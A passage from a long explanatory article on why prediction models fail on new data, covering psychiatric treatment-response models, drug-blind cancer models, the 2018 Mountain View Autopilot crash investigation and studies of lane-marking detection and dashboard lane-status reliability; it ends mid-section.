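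The models may also have failed because the trials recorded too little, or the wrong things. They had no information on patients' social circumstances, for example. In *Machine learning detects hidden treatment response patterns*, Auger and Scott (2025) simulated a trial of 1,000 patients in which three variables determined who responded to the drug. A model with all the variables classified 97.8% of patients correctly. When they removed one variable, accuracy fell to 69.4%, compared with about 56% for calling everyone a non-responder. Auger and Scott chose the response rule themselves, and real drug response may not depend so sharply on three variables.

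The third reason is that outcomes depend on how a trial recruited and treated its patients. A model can't learn the effect of such a feature from one trial, because the feature is the same for every patient in it. Let x be a fact about the patient and z the trial's recruiting procedure, and suppose the chance of remission is

a + bx + cz + dxz

If z = 1 for everyone in the trial, this becomes

(a + c) + (b + d)x

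The data determine the two sums but not their parts, just as early epidemic data determine only β − 1/D. Suppose b = −0.1 and d = 0.3. Remission then rises with x in this trial (slope 0.2) but falls with x in a trial where z = 0 (slope −0.1). Cross-validation on this trial's data would give a slope of 0.2 each time.

Pooling four trials helps only a little. It provides at most four recruiting procedures to compare, and the trials also differ in patient age, location and much else, so there is no good way to identify which difference matters.

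The terms c and d harm predictions in different ways. If only c matters, the new trial has more or fewer remissions overall, but the model still ranks its patients correctly. Its cut-off for predicting remission is then wrong, and balanced accuracy can fall close to 0.5. This could have happened in the five trials, where remission rates ranged from 24% to 47%.

*Exploratory integrative machine learning analysis of miRNA datasets* (2026) describes an oral cancer model that ranked samples from an unfamiliar dataset fairly well, scoring a cancer sample above a healthy one 81% of the time. But at the original cut-off it found only 15% of the cancers, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.58. Developers can fix this kind of error by resetting the cut-off with a modest amount of local data. If the model relies on a spurious cue, they have to relearn its weights.

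### Too many predictors

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, replied that the models may have failed simply because 217 predictors were too many for the number of patients. As researchers add predictors, performance on new patients often rises and then declines, because each useless predictor gives the model another chance to fit noise.

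They tested this on 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including the original five. They pooled all the patients and drew training and test sets at random, in the same sizes as in the leave-one-trial-out tests, so differences between trials could not lower the score. With 33 predictors (the 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment), an elastic net scored 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, the score fell to 0.54, the same as the original average across trials.

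A score of 0.54 can therefore arise without any deployment shift, though there may still have been one. The five original leave-one-trial-out scores for the elastic net all lie within the range that random sampling produced, both with and without the useless columns, so we can't tell from them whether a shift occurred. Using random numbers in place of real blood tests and psychiatric histories is also a pessimistic assumption, because the real data may contain some information.

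Within single trials, models with all 217 predictors and far fewer patients scored 0.60. If the number of predictors were the whole problem, those models should have done worse than the pooled ones. Luck in choosing among 400 settings may explain part of the difference, and so may patterns that held only within one trial.

Results improved when Hieronymus and colleagues used more data and only the 33 predictors. They trained a combination of five kinds of model on data from up to 4,384 patients. It scored 0.63 on held-back patients and 0.68 on 1,508 patients from three further trials. When they left out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 of the scores fell within the range expected from random splits, whereas about 17 would be expected to if the trials did not differ.

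The 0.68 needs some caution because the three further trials had no placebo group and far fewer dropouts, which may have made their outcomes easier to predict than those in the internal test. The researchers also chose the 33 predictors partly for their promise in earlier analyses. They describe their scores as far from clinically useful.

Their simulations suggest why better scores are hard to get. With 400 patients and ten strong predictors among 90 useless ones, an elastic net did as well as any model could. With 1,600 patients and 50 very weak predictors among 450 useless ones, it reached only 41% of the best possible performance. Researchers have studied the usual clinical measurements for decades, so they would probably have noticed any strong, simple predictor by now. Any remaining predictors are likely to be weak or complicated, and a single trial is too small to find them reliably.

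### Models that held up elsewhere

In *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, Van Mens, Lokkerbol and colleagues (2023) trained a model at each of three Dutch mental-health organisations and tested it at the other two. They used 6,452 records of short treatments, mostly for anxiety or depression. The models had to predict which patients' distress scores would improve by less than 8 points by the end of treatment.

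The study reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who did not improve than to a random patient who did. Random guessing would again score 0.5. The AUC was between 0.77 and 0.80 at every organisation, whether or not the model had been trained there. Balanced accuracy in the external tests, calculated from the published error rates, was 0.70 to 0.73.

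Each model could choose among 163 variables, but the dominant one was the change in distress score between the start of treatment and the first questionnaire during it. Some of its predictive power comes from arithmetic, because the total change includes the early change. If the early and later changes vary equally and independently, the early change will have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the total in any clinic.

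One model also gave some weight to whether a patient's absence from work had gone unrecorded. This probably reflects paperwork more than illness, so the cue could easily fail at another organisation. It could do little harm, because its weight was about a tenth of the weight on early change.

The three organisations collected their data under a common protocol, which made transfer easier. Van Mens and colleagues excluded about four fifths of the records because a questionnaire was missing. The excluded patients were similar to the rest in age, sex, diagnosis and initial severity, but their treatment may have gone differently.

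Early change also helps predict outcomes in depression studies. In *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications*, Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained models on STAR*D, a large American study, and tested them on 180 patients from CAN-BIND-1, a Canadian one. Patients took citalopram in the American study and the closely related escitalopram in the Canadian one. The predictors included data from the second week of treatment. The best balanced accuracy was 77% for remission (a low final symptom score) and 65% for response (a fall of at least half in the score).

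Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, measured how much early changes in symptoms improve prediction. They trained models on CAN-BIND-1 and tested them on EMBARC, an American trial of sertraline, and then did the reverse. With six facts known before treatment, balanced accuracy was 0.59 to 0.61. Adding the change in symptoms by week two raised it to between 0.66 and 0.69. The patients and method were the same, so the improvement came from the added information. But doctors have that information only after a patient has taken the drug for two weeks, too late to help choose which drug to start.

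However, a model can predict better than chance in a new group of patients without using early change. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, used only information from before treatment to predict remission from psychosis at three months. Two of them had also worked on the 2024 study of five trials. They trained one model on 594 people with established schizophrenia (average age 41) and another on 323 people in a first episode (average age 26). Remission was more than twice as common in the younger group, but each model still beat chance on the other group.

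| Study | Predictors | Balanced accuracy on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Chekroud and colleagues | 217, before treatment | 0.54 |
| Zhukovsky and colleagues | 6, before treatment | 0.59–0.61 |
| Coutts and colleagues | 91, before treatment | 0.64–0.66 |
| Hieronymus and colleagues | 33, before treatment | 0.68 |
| Zhukovsky and colleagues | The same 6, plus change by week two | 0.66–0.69 |
| Nunez and colleagues | Includes data from week two | 0.65 (response), 0.77 (remission) |
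| Van Mens and colleagues | 163, including early change | 0.70–0.73 |

The rows differ in illness, outcome and length of treatment, so small gaps between their results mean little. Similarity between the patients can't be the main requirement, because the models for psychosis worked across large differences in age and stage of illness. The ratio of patients to predictors can't fully explain the results either. Coutts and colleagues had 3.5 patients per predictor in their smaller group, fewer than in any of the leave-one-trial-out tests on the five antipsychotic trials, and still got a better result. Their data included unemployment and two cognitive tests, which ranked among the more important predictors. This fits the idea that the five trials had not recorded enough useful predictors.

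Whether a model works in a new group of patients also depends on the outcome it predicts. Coutts and colleagues could predict remission in the other group, but not whether symptoms had fallen by at least 25%. Nunez and colleagues likewise did better on remission than on response. Remission depends on how severe a patient's symptoms are at the end, so someone who starts with mild symptoms needs less improvement to reach it. A model can learn this pattern from any group of patients and apply it to almost any other.

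There is evidence that the psychosis models relied partly on the initial severity of patients' illness. When Coutts and colleagues divided the people with established schizophrenia into four groups by initial severity, the remission model scored between 50% and 62% within each group, compared with 69% overall. Initial severity therefore seems to account for a good part of the overall score, though the scores of 60% to 62% in the two middle groups suggest that the model had also learned something else.

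The current severity of depression is fairly easy to predict in new samples. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, built a model that estimates it from five variables. The estimates correlated with actual scores at between 0.48 and 0.73 in nine outside samples. Forecasts of how well people with psychosis will function later are less dependable. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* (2025) reviewed four externally tested models, and all did worse on the outside data. One lost 2.3% in accuracy, while another fell from a balanced accuracy of 78.9% to 59.3%.

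### Who will recover, and whom the drug will help

A model may predict recovery in a new trial without capturing any effect of the drug. In the 18 trials that Hieronymus and colleagues analysed, 36.4% of patients who stayed on an antipsychotic for four weeks had a remission, compared with 31.1% of those who stayed on placebo. More patients dropped out on placebo, so the comparison is rough. But unless the drugs also prevented remission in many people, most of those who recovered on a drug would have recovered without it.

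*Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) separates prognostic features, which predict the outcome regardless of treatment, from predictive features, which predict how much better one treatment will work than another. Only predictive features can help a doctor choose a drug, but most studies in the review did not distinguish the two. The clopidogrel studies needed a placebo group to make the same distinction.

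Zhukovsky and colleagues trained a model that used week-two data on patients who all took escitalopram, then tested it on patients in the first stage of EMBARC. It scored 0.69 on those who took sertraline and 0.66 on those who took a placebo, so it had mostly learned to recognise people who were getting better.

Brain scans may help predict response to the drug specifically. When Zhukovsky and colleagues added the connections of one region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, to their pre-treatment model, its score rose from 0.61 to 0.63 on those sertraline patients and fell from 0.59 to 0.55 on the placebo patients. These are small changes in groups of about 110 people. The test in the other direction, on CAN-BIND-1, is weaker evidence because the researchers had also used CAN-BIND-1 to select the connections.

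The contrast is sharper for a model that predicts response to ketamine, also from brain scans. According to *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* (2026), its balanced accuracy was 60.0% on ketamine patients from other sites and 41.1% on patients given a saltwater placebo, which was no better than chance. Both results are necessary, because failure on the placebo patients alone could mean that the model is bad.

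Trials are usually too small to find predictive features. If researchers split a trial into two equal halves, say men and women, the difference between the drug's effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Measuring that difference as precisely as the overall effect takes four times as many patients, and most trials enrol only enough to measure the overall effect.

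### Drugs the model has never seen

Cancer researchers face a harder version of the problem because they want to predict how well a *new* drug will work. Their models learn from experiments in which each of several hundred drugs is applied to many cell lines, which are tumour cells kept growing in laboratories. In the usual test, every drug and cell line can appear in both the training and the test data. Performance drops sharply in a drug-blind test, where the test drugs are absent from the training data.

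Herbert, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Monotherapy cancer drug-blind response prediction is limited to intraclass generalization*, scrambled the data to find out what drug response models learn. When they shuffled each drug's results among the cell lines, the model could still learn how strong the drug was on average but not which cells it killed. Performance on the usual test fell by only 10% to 15%. When they instead shuffled each cell line's results among the drugs, performance fell by 60% to 90%, so the models had mostly learned each drug's typical strength.

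Unlike in the schizophrenia trials, researchers can identify the shortcut here as the drug's average strength. This is a good feature for predicting further results with the same drug. A new drug has no known average, so a model that relies on this feature has little information for predicting the drug's results. Whether the feature is core or spurious depends on the model's intended use.

Herbert and colleagues then trained 1,641 models on different selections of drugs and recorded which training drugs improved the predictions for each drug. For 224 of 230 drugs, the most helpful training drug was the drug itself. Most of the remaining help came from drugs that attack cancer cells in the same or a closely related way. No drug improved the predictions for drugs in general.

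Some drugs worsened the models' predictions for other drugs. The models received each drug's structure as a chemical fingerprint, a list of the molecular fragments it contains. Three drugs that act on metabolism had fingerprints very similar to those of a group of drugs that block MEK, a protein involved in cell growth. On average, the three resembled the MEK blockers more than the MEK blockers resembled one another, but the two groups affected cells differently. Herbert and colleagues think this resemblance misled the models.

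Models trained on drugs that share one mechanism made better predictions than models trained on all the drugs together, with as little as a tenth of the data. This could help with a new drug that shares a mechanism with known drugs, but not with one whose mechanism is new. All of these results come from cells in a laboratory, so a model that passed the drug-blind test might still fail in patients.

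## Worn lane lines and the 2018 Mountain View crash

Researchers can measure how much worse a drug-response model does on hundreds of new patients, but a crash happens once, and investigators have to work out its cause from the surviving evidence.

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 70.8 mph. The driver died. He was using Autopilot, which combined Autosteer, a lane-keeping system, with cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Most of what is known about the crash comes from *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but it can't order them.

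The crash happened at 9:27 a.m. in clear, dry weather, so it can show how worn markings affect a lane-keeping system, but not how darkness affects it.

### The road and the last ten seconds

The car was travelling south on US Highway 101 in the second lane from the left. The lane to its left was an exit to another highway. Where the two lanes diverged, the white line between them split in two around a triangle of pavement called a gore. The gore was 630 feet (192 m) long and about 17.5 feet (5.3 m) wide at its far end. A crash attenuator, which collapses on impact to slow a car gradually, stood at that end in front of the barrier.

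The gore had no stripes inside it to mark it as closed to traffic. The line on its right side, which was also the left line of the Tesla's lane, had faded along the first half of the gore. The line on its left side was easier to see.

The car's log recorded its movements about once a second:

| Seconds before impact | Distance to attenuator (feet) | Speed (mph) | Steering wheel | Car ahead (feet) |
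|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 938 | 65.7 | 1.3° left | 84 |
| 6.9 | 654 | 64.2 | 1.6° left | 84 |
| 5.9 | 560 | 64.1 | 5.6° left | 82 |
| 4.9 | 466 | 63.1 | 0.8° left | 80 |
| 3.9 | 375 | 61.9 | 0.3° right | None |
| 2.9 | 284 | 62.4 | 1.1° right | None |
| 1.9 | 190 | 65.3 | 1.0° right | None |
| 0.9 | 92 | 68.4 | 3.8° left | None |
| 0 | 0 | 70.8 | Not recorded | None |

The Tesla was following a sedan in its lane when Autosteer steered left, 5.9 seconds before impact. Two seconds later the car was entirely inside the gore and no longer detected the sedan, which had stayed in the lane. The driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph, so with no car ahead the Tesla accelerated. Its speed rose from 61.9 mph to 70.8 mph, which increased its kinetic energy by about 31%.

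Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car gave no warning that it had left its lane, which makes this a silent failure.

### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB concluded that Autosteer entered the gore because its vision software could not accurately keep the car in the correct lane, but investigators did not determine exactly why. Tesla's engineers surmised that the system had probably lost track of the lane lines for a moment "and/or identified a stronger lane line" along the gore's left edge. Elsewhere in their report, the investigators state the momentary loss as fact, which goes further than their evidence.

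The Board's staff thought the faded paint might have caused the swerve but could not say for sure. Footage from the Tesla's own camera might have settled the question. The investigator Don Karol said at the Board's meeting in February 2020 that none was available because the crash had badly damaged the car's computer, The Almanac reported. A dashcam in an oncoming car had filmed the Tesla in the gore, but it could not show what the Tesla's camera had seen.

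Sunlight is another possible cause. The sun was 6 degrees to the left of the camera's view and about 26 degrees above the horizon, and Tesla's manual warned that bright light could interfere with Autosteer. Four days later, investigators drove the same stretch at about the same time of day. They noticed only minor glare and could see the lines clearly, but could not determine how the light had affected the camera.

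The investigators were more confident about the missing stripes, which they thought likely did not contribute to the crash. California's transport department painted chevrons in the gore that July, but Tesla told the investigators that such stripes would not have changed the software's behavior at the time. The finding seems to rest mainly on this statement. If Tesla was right, the software could not use a marking meant to keep human drivers out.

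### Earlier swerves at the same place

The driver had told his family and a friend that Autopilot repeatedly steered towards this gore. Four days before the crash, he wrote in a text message that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

Investigators checked 15 days of logs from the driver's morning drives and found two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times Autosteer turned left, and he steered back to the right within two seconds. The logs contained no GPS positions, so they inferred the location from his route and daily routine. If he had reacted as quickly on 23 March, he would have had about 375 feet left before the attenuator.

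The software changed between the two events. On 12 March, a service centre installed the version the car was running when it crashed. That version's number, 2018.10, indicates a release in the tenth week of the year, after the February swerve. A fault in a single release is therefore unlikely to explain both events.

Tesla could have looked for the same pattern across its whole fleet. Suppose 200 Teslas a day used Autopilot in that lane, and one in 100 swerved towards the gore before its driver corrected it. There would be 14 corrections a week. If the usual rate at similar exits were one in 10,000, the expected number would be 0.14 a week, and a given exit would have three or more corrections by chance in only about one week in 2,400. A search of thousands of exits would raise some false alarms, but 14 corrections would stand out.

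These numbers are invented. The driver's car swerved on at least two of the 15 days, a much higher rate than one in 100, but a driver who later crashed there is not a representative sample. A real search would also need the position of each correction and a way to exclude ordinary lane changes. Engineers could use the results to decide where to investigate, but they would still have to find the cause.

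When the NTSB asked Tesla for any studies of driver habits with Autopilot on, Tesla's lawyers replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits". They said the company relied on sources such as engineering experience, complaints and service visits, which they called subjective and anecdotal.

According to repair records, cars had already damaged this exit's attenuator at least 12 times since 2006, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit attenuator in the district. That history was a reason to examine the exit before sending a lane-keeping system through it. The crashes don't show that people misread the lines, though, since drivers also crash because they are speeding or drunk.

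### A spurious cue or a lost signal

The paint had partly worn away, so the camera may have had too little information to find the edge of the lane, which is a core feature for a lane-keeping system. If paint this worn was rare in the training data, that would be a deployment shift, but it would not involve a spurious cue.

Alternatively, the software may have relied on a spurious cue, the prominence of a line, to find the left edge of the lane. The most prominent line on the left marks that edge on most roads, but at this exit it belonged to the neighbouring lane.

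Some of the evidence suggests that the car followed the wrong line. Autosteer used the position of the car ahead as well as the lane lines, and according to the log, the Tesla was still detecting the sedan ahead when it turned left. If the software had only lost the lines, following the sedan would probably have kept the Tesla in its lane. In the investigators' reconstruction, the Tesla was near the middle of the gore 3.9 seconds before impact. If the gore widened evenly, it was about 7 feet wide at that point, so the car was roughly where Autosteer would have steered it if it had mistaken the gore's edges for the edges of a lane.

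But both things could have happened, as Tesla's "and/or" allows. The software may have lost the faded line for a moment, drifted left, and then picked up the gore's two lines because they were now the nearest. Even if it favored the stronger line, this may have been a reasonable response to a poor image. The spurious-cue explanation requires that the image still showed enough of the correct line to follow and that the software relied on prominence anyway. People could see the line, but without the footage nobody knows how clearly it appeared in the camera's images.

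Engineers could have tested the cause of the swerve by running the same software on video of the approach, with the gore's left line digitally dimmed and the faded right line unchanged. If the swerve disappeared, the stronger line must have been drawing the car to the left. If it remained, the faded line or the sunlight would be more likely causes. Repainting the right line would be less informative, because the swerve should disappear under either explanation. The NTSB did not report any such experiment.

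The crash is therefore reasonable evidence that worn markings can cause a lane-keeping system to fail on a clear morning, but only weak evidence that this system relied on a spurious cue.

### Why nothing else prevented the death

The driver might have avoided the fatal crash despite the steering error. The NTSB named his failure to respond as part of the probable cause and attributed it to overreliance on Autopilot and probable distraction by a phone game. The game was open on his phone when he crashed, and the phone's data use was consistent with online play. Investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone, but he did not try to avoid the barrier, which was in plain view.

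Autopilot monitored the driver's attention poorly. It relied on the small forces his hands put on the steering wheel, which are a weak indicator of where a driver is looking. It had warned him earlier in the trip, but not in the last 15 minutes, although his hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. In these conditions, the software allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel before its first alert.

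The separate collision-warning and automatic-braking systems did not react because Tesla had designed them mainly to detect vehicles. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tested such systems only with vehicle-shaped targets and at speeds up to 45 mph.

A Toyota had crushed the attenuator 11 days before the Tesla crash, hitting it at more than 75 mph. The Toyota's driver survived. The highway police did not report the damage. The transport department did not discover it until eight days later, and replaced the attenuator only after the Tesla crash. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

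### What Tesla changed

According to the NTSB's chronology, Tesla released update 2018.10.4 on 14 March, nine days before the fatal crash, although the NTSB also lists it among the changes made afterwards. The update was meant to improve the recognition of faded lane markings. Tesla tried 13 times to send it to this car, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection, and nobody knows whether it would have prevented the swerve.

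A June 2018 Tesla update shortened the time a driver could keep both hands off the wheel before getting an alert. At 90 mph, for example, the first alert now came after 10 seconds. The update also added an immediate alert for hands-off drivers if the software detected an unusual lane line, or found neither a valid lane line nor a car ahead.

The immediate alert might have helped in Mountain View if the software had stopped detecting the lane lines. It might then have sounded once the sedan was no longer in front, roughly four seconds before impact. If the software had instead treated the gore's edges as the lines of an ordinary lane, nothing would have triggered the alert.

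The June update also added a warning and hard braking for some unknown objects in the car's path, up to 2.5 seconds before a collision. Neither requires the software to detect its lane error. Tesla intended them mainly to alert drivers and make crashes less severe, not to prevent every crash at highway speed.

### Restricting use and the investigations since

Tesla's instructions said that Autosteer was for highways with a central divider, clear markings and no cross-traffic. These were part of its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. But drivers could turn Autosteer on wherever it detected lane markings.

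In 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a road in Williston, Florida, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their systems to the conditions for which they had designed them. The other five replied, but according to The Almanac, Tesla still had not after 881 days. It did tell the Mountain View investigators that such limits were "not applicable" to a system like Autopilot, because the driver decides where to use it. In 2020 the NTSB repeated the recommendation and classified Tesla's response as unacceptable. It also repeated its call for NHTSA to verify that carmakers build in such limits, and asked the regulator to evaluate whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk.

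Restricting Autopilot by type of road would have turned it off in Williston and in Delray Beach, Florida, where a Tesla hit another crossing truck in 2019, because both roads had cross-traffic. Autopilot would still have been available in Mountain View, because Highway 101 is a divided highway without cross-traffic and only its faded lines failed to meet Tesla's conditions for using it. To exclude such a place, the car would have to assess the markings itself or use a map of known trouble spots, which drivers' corrections could help build.

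The recommendations have since changed, after two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the crashes, in which two Fords hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Ford monitored attention with a camera that watched the driver's eyes, a better sensor than Tesla's, but a brief glance at the road still reset the distraction timer.

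In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) closed its 2020 recommendations on driver monitoring and its 2017 recommendations on crash data and replaced them with more specific ones. The new recommendations would require cars with partial automation to record what the system was doing, notify the manufacturer of serious crashes, and warn drivers who take many short glances away from the road. The NTSB also called for federal guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds. The letters neither close nor repeat the recommendation that NHTSA verify limits on where these systems can operate.

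NHTSA responded that it would review the recommendations and had three investigations of BlueCruise pending, David Shepardson of Reuters reported. In June 2026, the agency opened a special investigation after a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

It had also begun two broader investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that still requires supervision. 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes both. One began in October 2025, after reports that some cars had run red lights or moved into oncoming lanes, and covers 2.88 million cars. The other began a year earlier, after four crashes in poor visibility, and covers about 2.4 million.

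## Driver assistance at night: lane markings and reflective clothing

The Mountain View crash happened in daylight. On a dry road, a lane-keeping camera often does no worse in the dark, because white lines reflect headlight beams back towards the car and can stand out more at night than by day. Rain and glare are harder for a camera than darkness, and shadows and reflections can look like lines.

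### How a camera finds a lane

A camera records the road as a grid of brightness values. Traditional software smooths this image and calculates how sharply the brightness changes from each pixel to the next. It keeps the sharpest changes as edges and fits straight lines or gentle curves through them. A painted line appears as two long edges close together. Neural networks have largely replaced these hand-written steps, but they too need the line to look different from the road around it.

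Engineers express this difference as a *contrast ratio*. Two versions are common:

- Michelson contrast = (L − R) / (L + R)
- Weber contrast = (L − R) / R

Here L is the brightness of the line and R is the brightness of the road beside it. If the line is three times as bright as the road, its Michelson contrast is 0.5 and its Weber contrast is 2. Michelson contrast can't exceed 1, but Weber contrast has no upper limit.

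On an unlit road at night, the contrast between lane markings and the road surface depends mostly on *retroreflectivity*, a measure of how much of a headlamp's light a surface returns towards the vehicle. Asphalt scatters most of the light away from the car. Road crews embed small glass or ceramic beads in the markings, which return much of the light until traffic wears them down. The Florida Department of Transportation describes instruments that measure retroreflectivity from a vehicle at highway speed.

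Rain covers the beads with water, so they return less light, and a wet road also reflects lamps and signs as bright streaks. Glare from a low sun or an oncoming headlamp can wash out the line in the image. When a road crew has only partly removed an old line, the leftover paint or scraped asphalt can have the same two long edges as a valid line, so the software may detect a lane boundary that no longer applies.

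### Darkness, rain and glare

In *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) photographed nine 100-metre stretches of a German motorway by day and by night. They measured the Weber contrast of the lines and gave each line an edge score. The score is the highest threshold that kept 80% of the line's edge pixels, divided by the lowest threshold that rejected 99% of all other edge pixels. If it is below 1, no single threshold can meet both conditions.

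| White lines | Dry day | Dry night | Wet night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: contrast | 0.67 | 4.98 | 1.16 |
| Flat: edge score | 6.0 | 22.5 | 1.2 |
| Structured: contrast | 0.63 | 4.87 | 3.98 |
| Structured: edge score | 7.6 | 24.0 | 5.0 |

Structured lines have a raised texture that lets water drain away. On the dry night, both flat and structured white lines were much easier to pick out than by day. On the wet night, four of the six flat lines had an edge score below 1, while all eight structured lines stayed above 1.

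The yellow tape that marked temporary lanes in work zones was an exception. Its average edge score fell from 6.1 on the dry day to 1.2 on the dry night and 0.2 on the wet night. The tape was also far less retroreflective than the average white line. A lane-keeping system that works well on permanent markings at night could therefore fail in a work zone.

Among the white lines, retroreflectivity accounted for 76% to 91% of the variation in camera contrast at night. The standard measure of a line's daytime brightness did not predict camera contrast by day. Road authorities chose both measures to suit human drivers.

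A test in one condition could not replace a test in another, because the misleading edges changed with the conditions. On one stretch of road, the edges of an asphalt patch could have been mistaken for a line by day but disappeared at night. A road sign's reflection produced false edges on the same stretch only when the road was dark and wet.

Good contrast in an image doesn't guarantee that software will find the line. Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, compared the two on an Austrian test track with a rain simulator and a bright lamp. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) They used images from an open-source driver-assistance program and measured Michelson contrast. Each cell gives the result for flat lines first and structured lines second:

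| Conditions | Contrast | Lines detected |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.25 / 0.19 | 88% / 76% |
| Night, dry | 0.59 / 0.66 | 87% / 84% |
| Day, heavy rain | 0.06 / 0.09 | 71% / 81% |
| Dusk, glare, dry | 0.24 / 0.18 | 81% / 77% |
| Dusk, glare, heavy rain | 0.03 / 0.02 | 53% / 39% |
| Night, glare, wet road | 0.02 / 0.08 | 56% / 87% |

The program did about as well on a dry night as on a dry day, although contrast was more than twice as high at night. Extra contrast seems to help little once a line is clear. Rain or a wet road greatly reduced the contrast of both kinds of line. The program detected flat lines less often in every test with rain or glare, and least often when glare and heavy rain came together. Its detection of structured lines fell sharply only in that combined condition.

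Across the five conditions in the main test area, the correlation between contrast and detection was 0.85 for flat lines and 0.42 for structured ones. With only five points, neither correlation is statistically significant. Certad and colleagues found no minimum contrast that a road authority could adopt as a standard. The program detected structured lines 87% of the time at a contrast of 0.08, but flat lines only 71% of the time at 0.06. They attribute this to the program also using other features of the road.

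The four authors conclude that structured markings should be mandatory. Two of them work for a company that makes road-marking materials, and one of those two also took part in the German study. Their figures support structured lines on wet roads, except in the test at dusk with glare and rain. On dry roads, the program detected flat lines slightly more often than structured ones.

### What the dashboard shows

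Drivers can't see what the lane-keeping camera detects. Their main information from the car is a dashboard status showing whether the system has found the lane lines. Researchers have built more sophisticated monitors that detect unfamiliar input, but production cars display this simpler status. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how far drivers can trust this status.

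Yang and colleagues used recordings from 13 car models: eight Toyota and Lexus models, four Hyundais and one Honda. After removing duplicates and unusable files, they had 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of driving. The recordings came from a collection of drives on which lane keeping was difficult, so failures should be more common in them than in everyday driving.

For each second, they had three yes-or-no signals:

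- whether the dashboard status was "not detected"
- whether a separate windscreen camera, running the open-source program openpilot, had low confidence that it could see the lane line
- whether the driver steered unusually hard within the next three seconds

None of these signals is a fully reliable label. Whether a marking is perceivable depends on wear, light, weather and the camera, so nobody can label every second correctly. Statisticians developed *latent-class models* for a similar problem in medicine, where doctors have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. Yang and colleagues applied one of these models to the cars. It assumes that every second belongs to one of two hidden classes, degraded or not degraded, and estimates each signal's accuracy from how often the signals agree.

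Let π be the share of seconds that are degraded. A signal's sensitivity, Se, is the share of degraded seconds in which it is on, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of other seconds in which it is off. All three signals should then be on together in this share of seconds:

π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

Similar formulas cover the other seven combinations of on and off. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce how often each combination occurred. It estimated that 13% of seconds were degraded, and gave these results for the signals:

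| Signal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard status | 47% | 84% |
| Third-party camera | 80% | 99% |
| Hard steering | 29% | 94% |

With these numbers, the formula gives 1.4%. If the three signals were unrelated, they would all be on together in only 0.2% of seconds. In the model, the extra agreement comes from moments when the markings were hard to perceive.

This works only if the signals make their errors independently within each class. If the two cameras tend to err in the same scenes, the model overestimates their accuracy. The data can't be used to detect this, because eight combinations whose shares add up to 100% provide only seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with several assumed levels of correlation between the dashboard status and the third-party camera. The estimated sensitivity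 of the status fell to between 39% and 45%.

They did not repeat it for the third-party camera and the steering, where the assumption looks weaker. Many of the seconds with low camera confidence came in sharp turns, when drivers also steer hard. Once Yang and colleagues accounted for the steering the road required, hard steering was no more likely after seconds in which only the third-party camera had trouble. Some of the agreement between these two signals therefore comes from bends in the road, and the camera's 80% may be too high.

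The dashboard's 47% figure is more reliable, because a direct count gives nearly the same result. Of the 4,054 seconds in which the third-party camera had low confidence, the dashboard showed "not detected" in 1,818, or 45%. But this count treats the third-party camera as the reference, and the car's own camera may sometimes have detected a line that the third-party camera missed.

A "detected" status was right 92% of the time, slightly better than a display that always showed "detected", which would have been right 87% of the time. A "not detected" status was right only 30% of the time, and frequent false alarms can lead drivers to ignore a display or switch the system off.

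The Honda had a sensitivity of 79%, compared with 46% for Toyota and Lexus and 44% for Hyundai. Yang and colleagues also looked at episodes in which the third-party camera had low confidence for at least two seconds. The status never changed to "not detected" in 10% of these episodes for the Honda, 50% for Toyota and Lexus, and 54% for Hyundai. When the status did change, it usually changed at once, so the typical failure was a missing report rather than a late one. The Honda results suggest that more complete reporting is possible, but they come from a single model on different roads, so they don't show that Honda's system is better in general.

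### Night, worn lines and silent seconds

The next table gives odds ratios for a "not detected" status. Yang and colleagues compared each type of marking with clear markings, night with day, and wet roads with dry ones. A ratio above 1 means "not detected" was more common in the harder condition, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The last column gives the corresponding ratios for low-confidence readings from the third-party camera.

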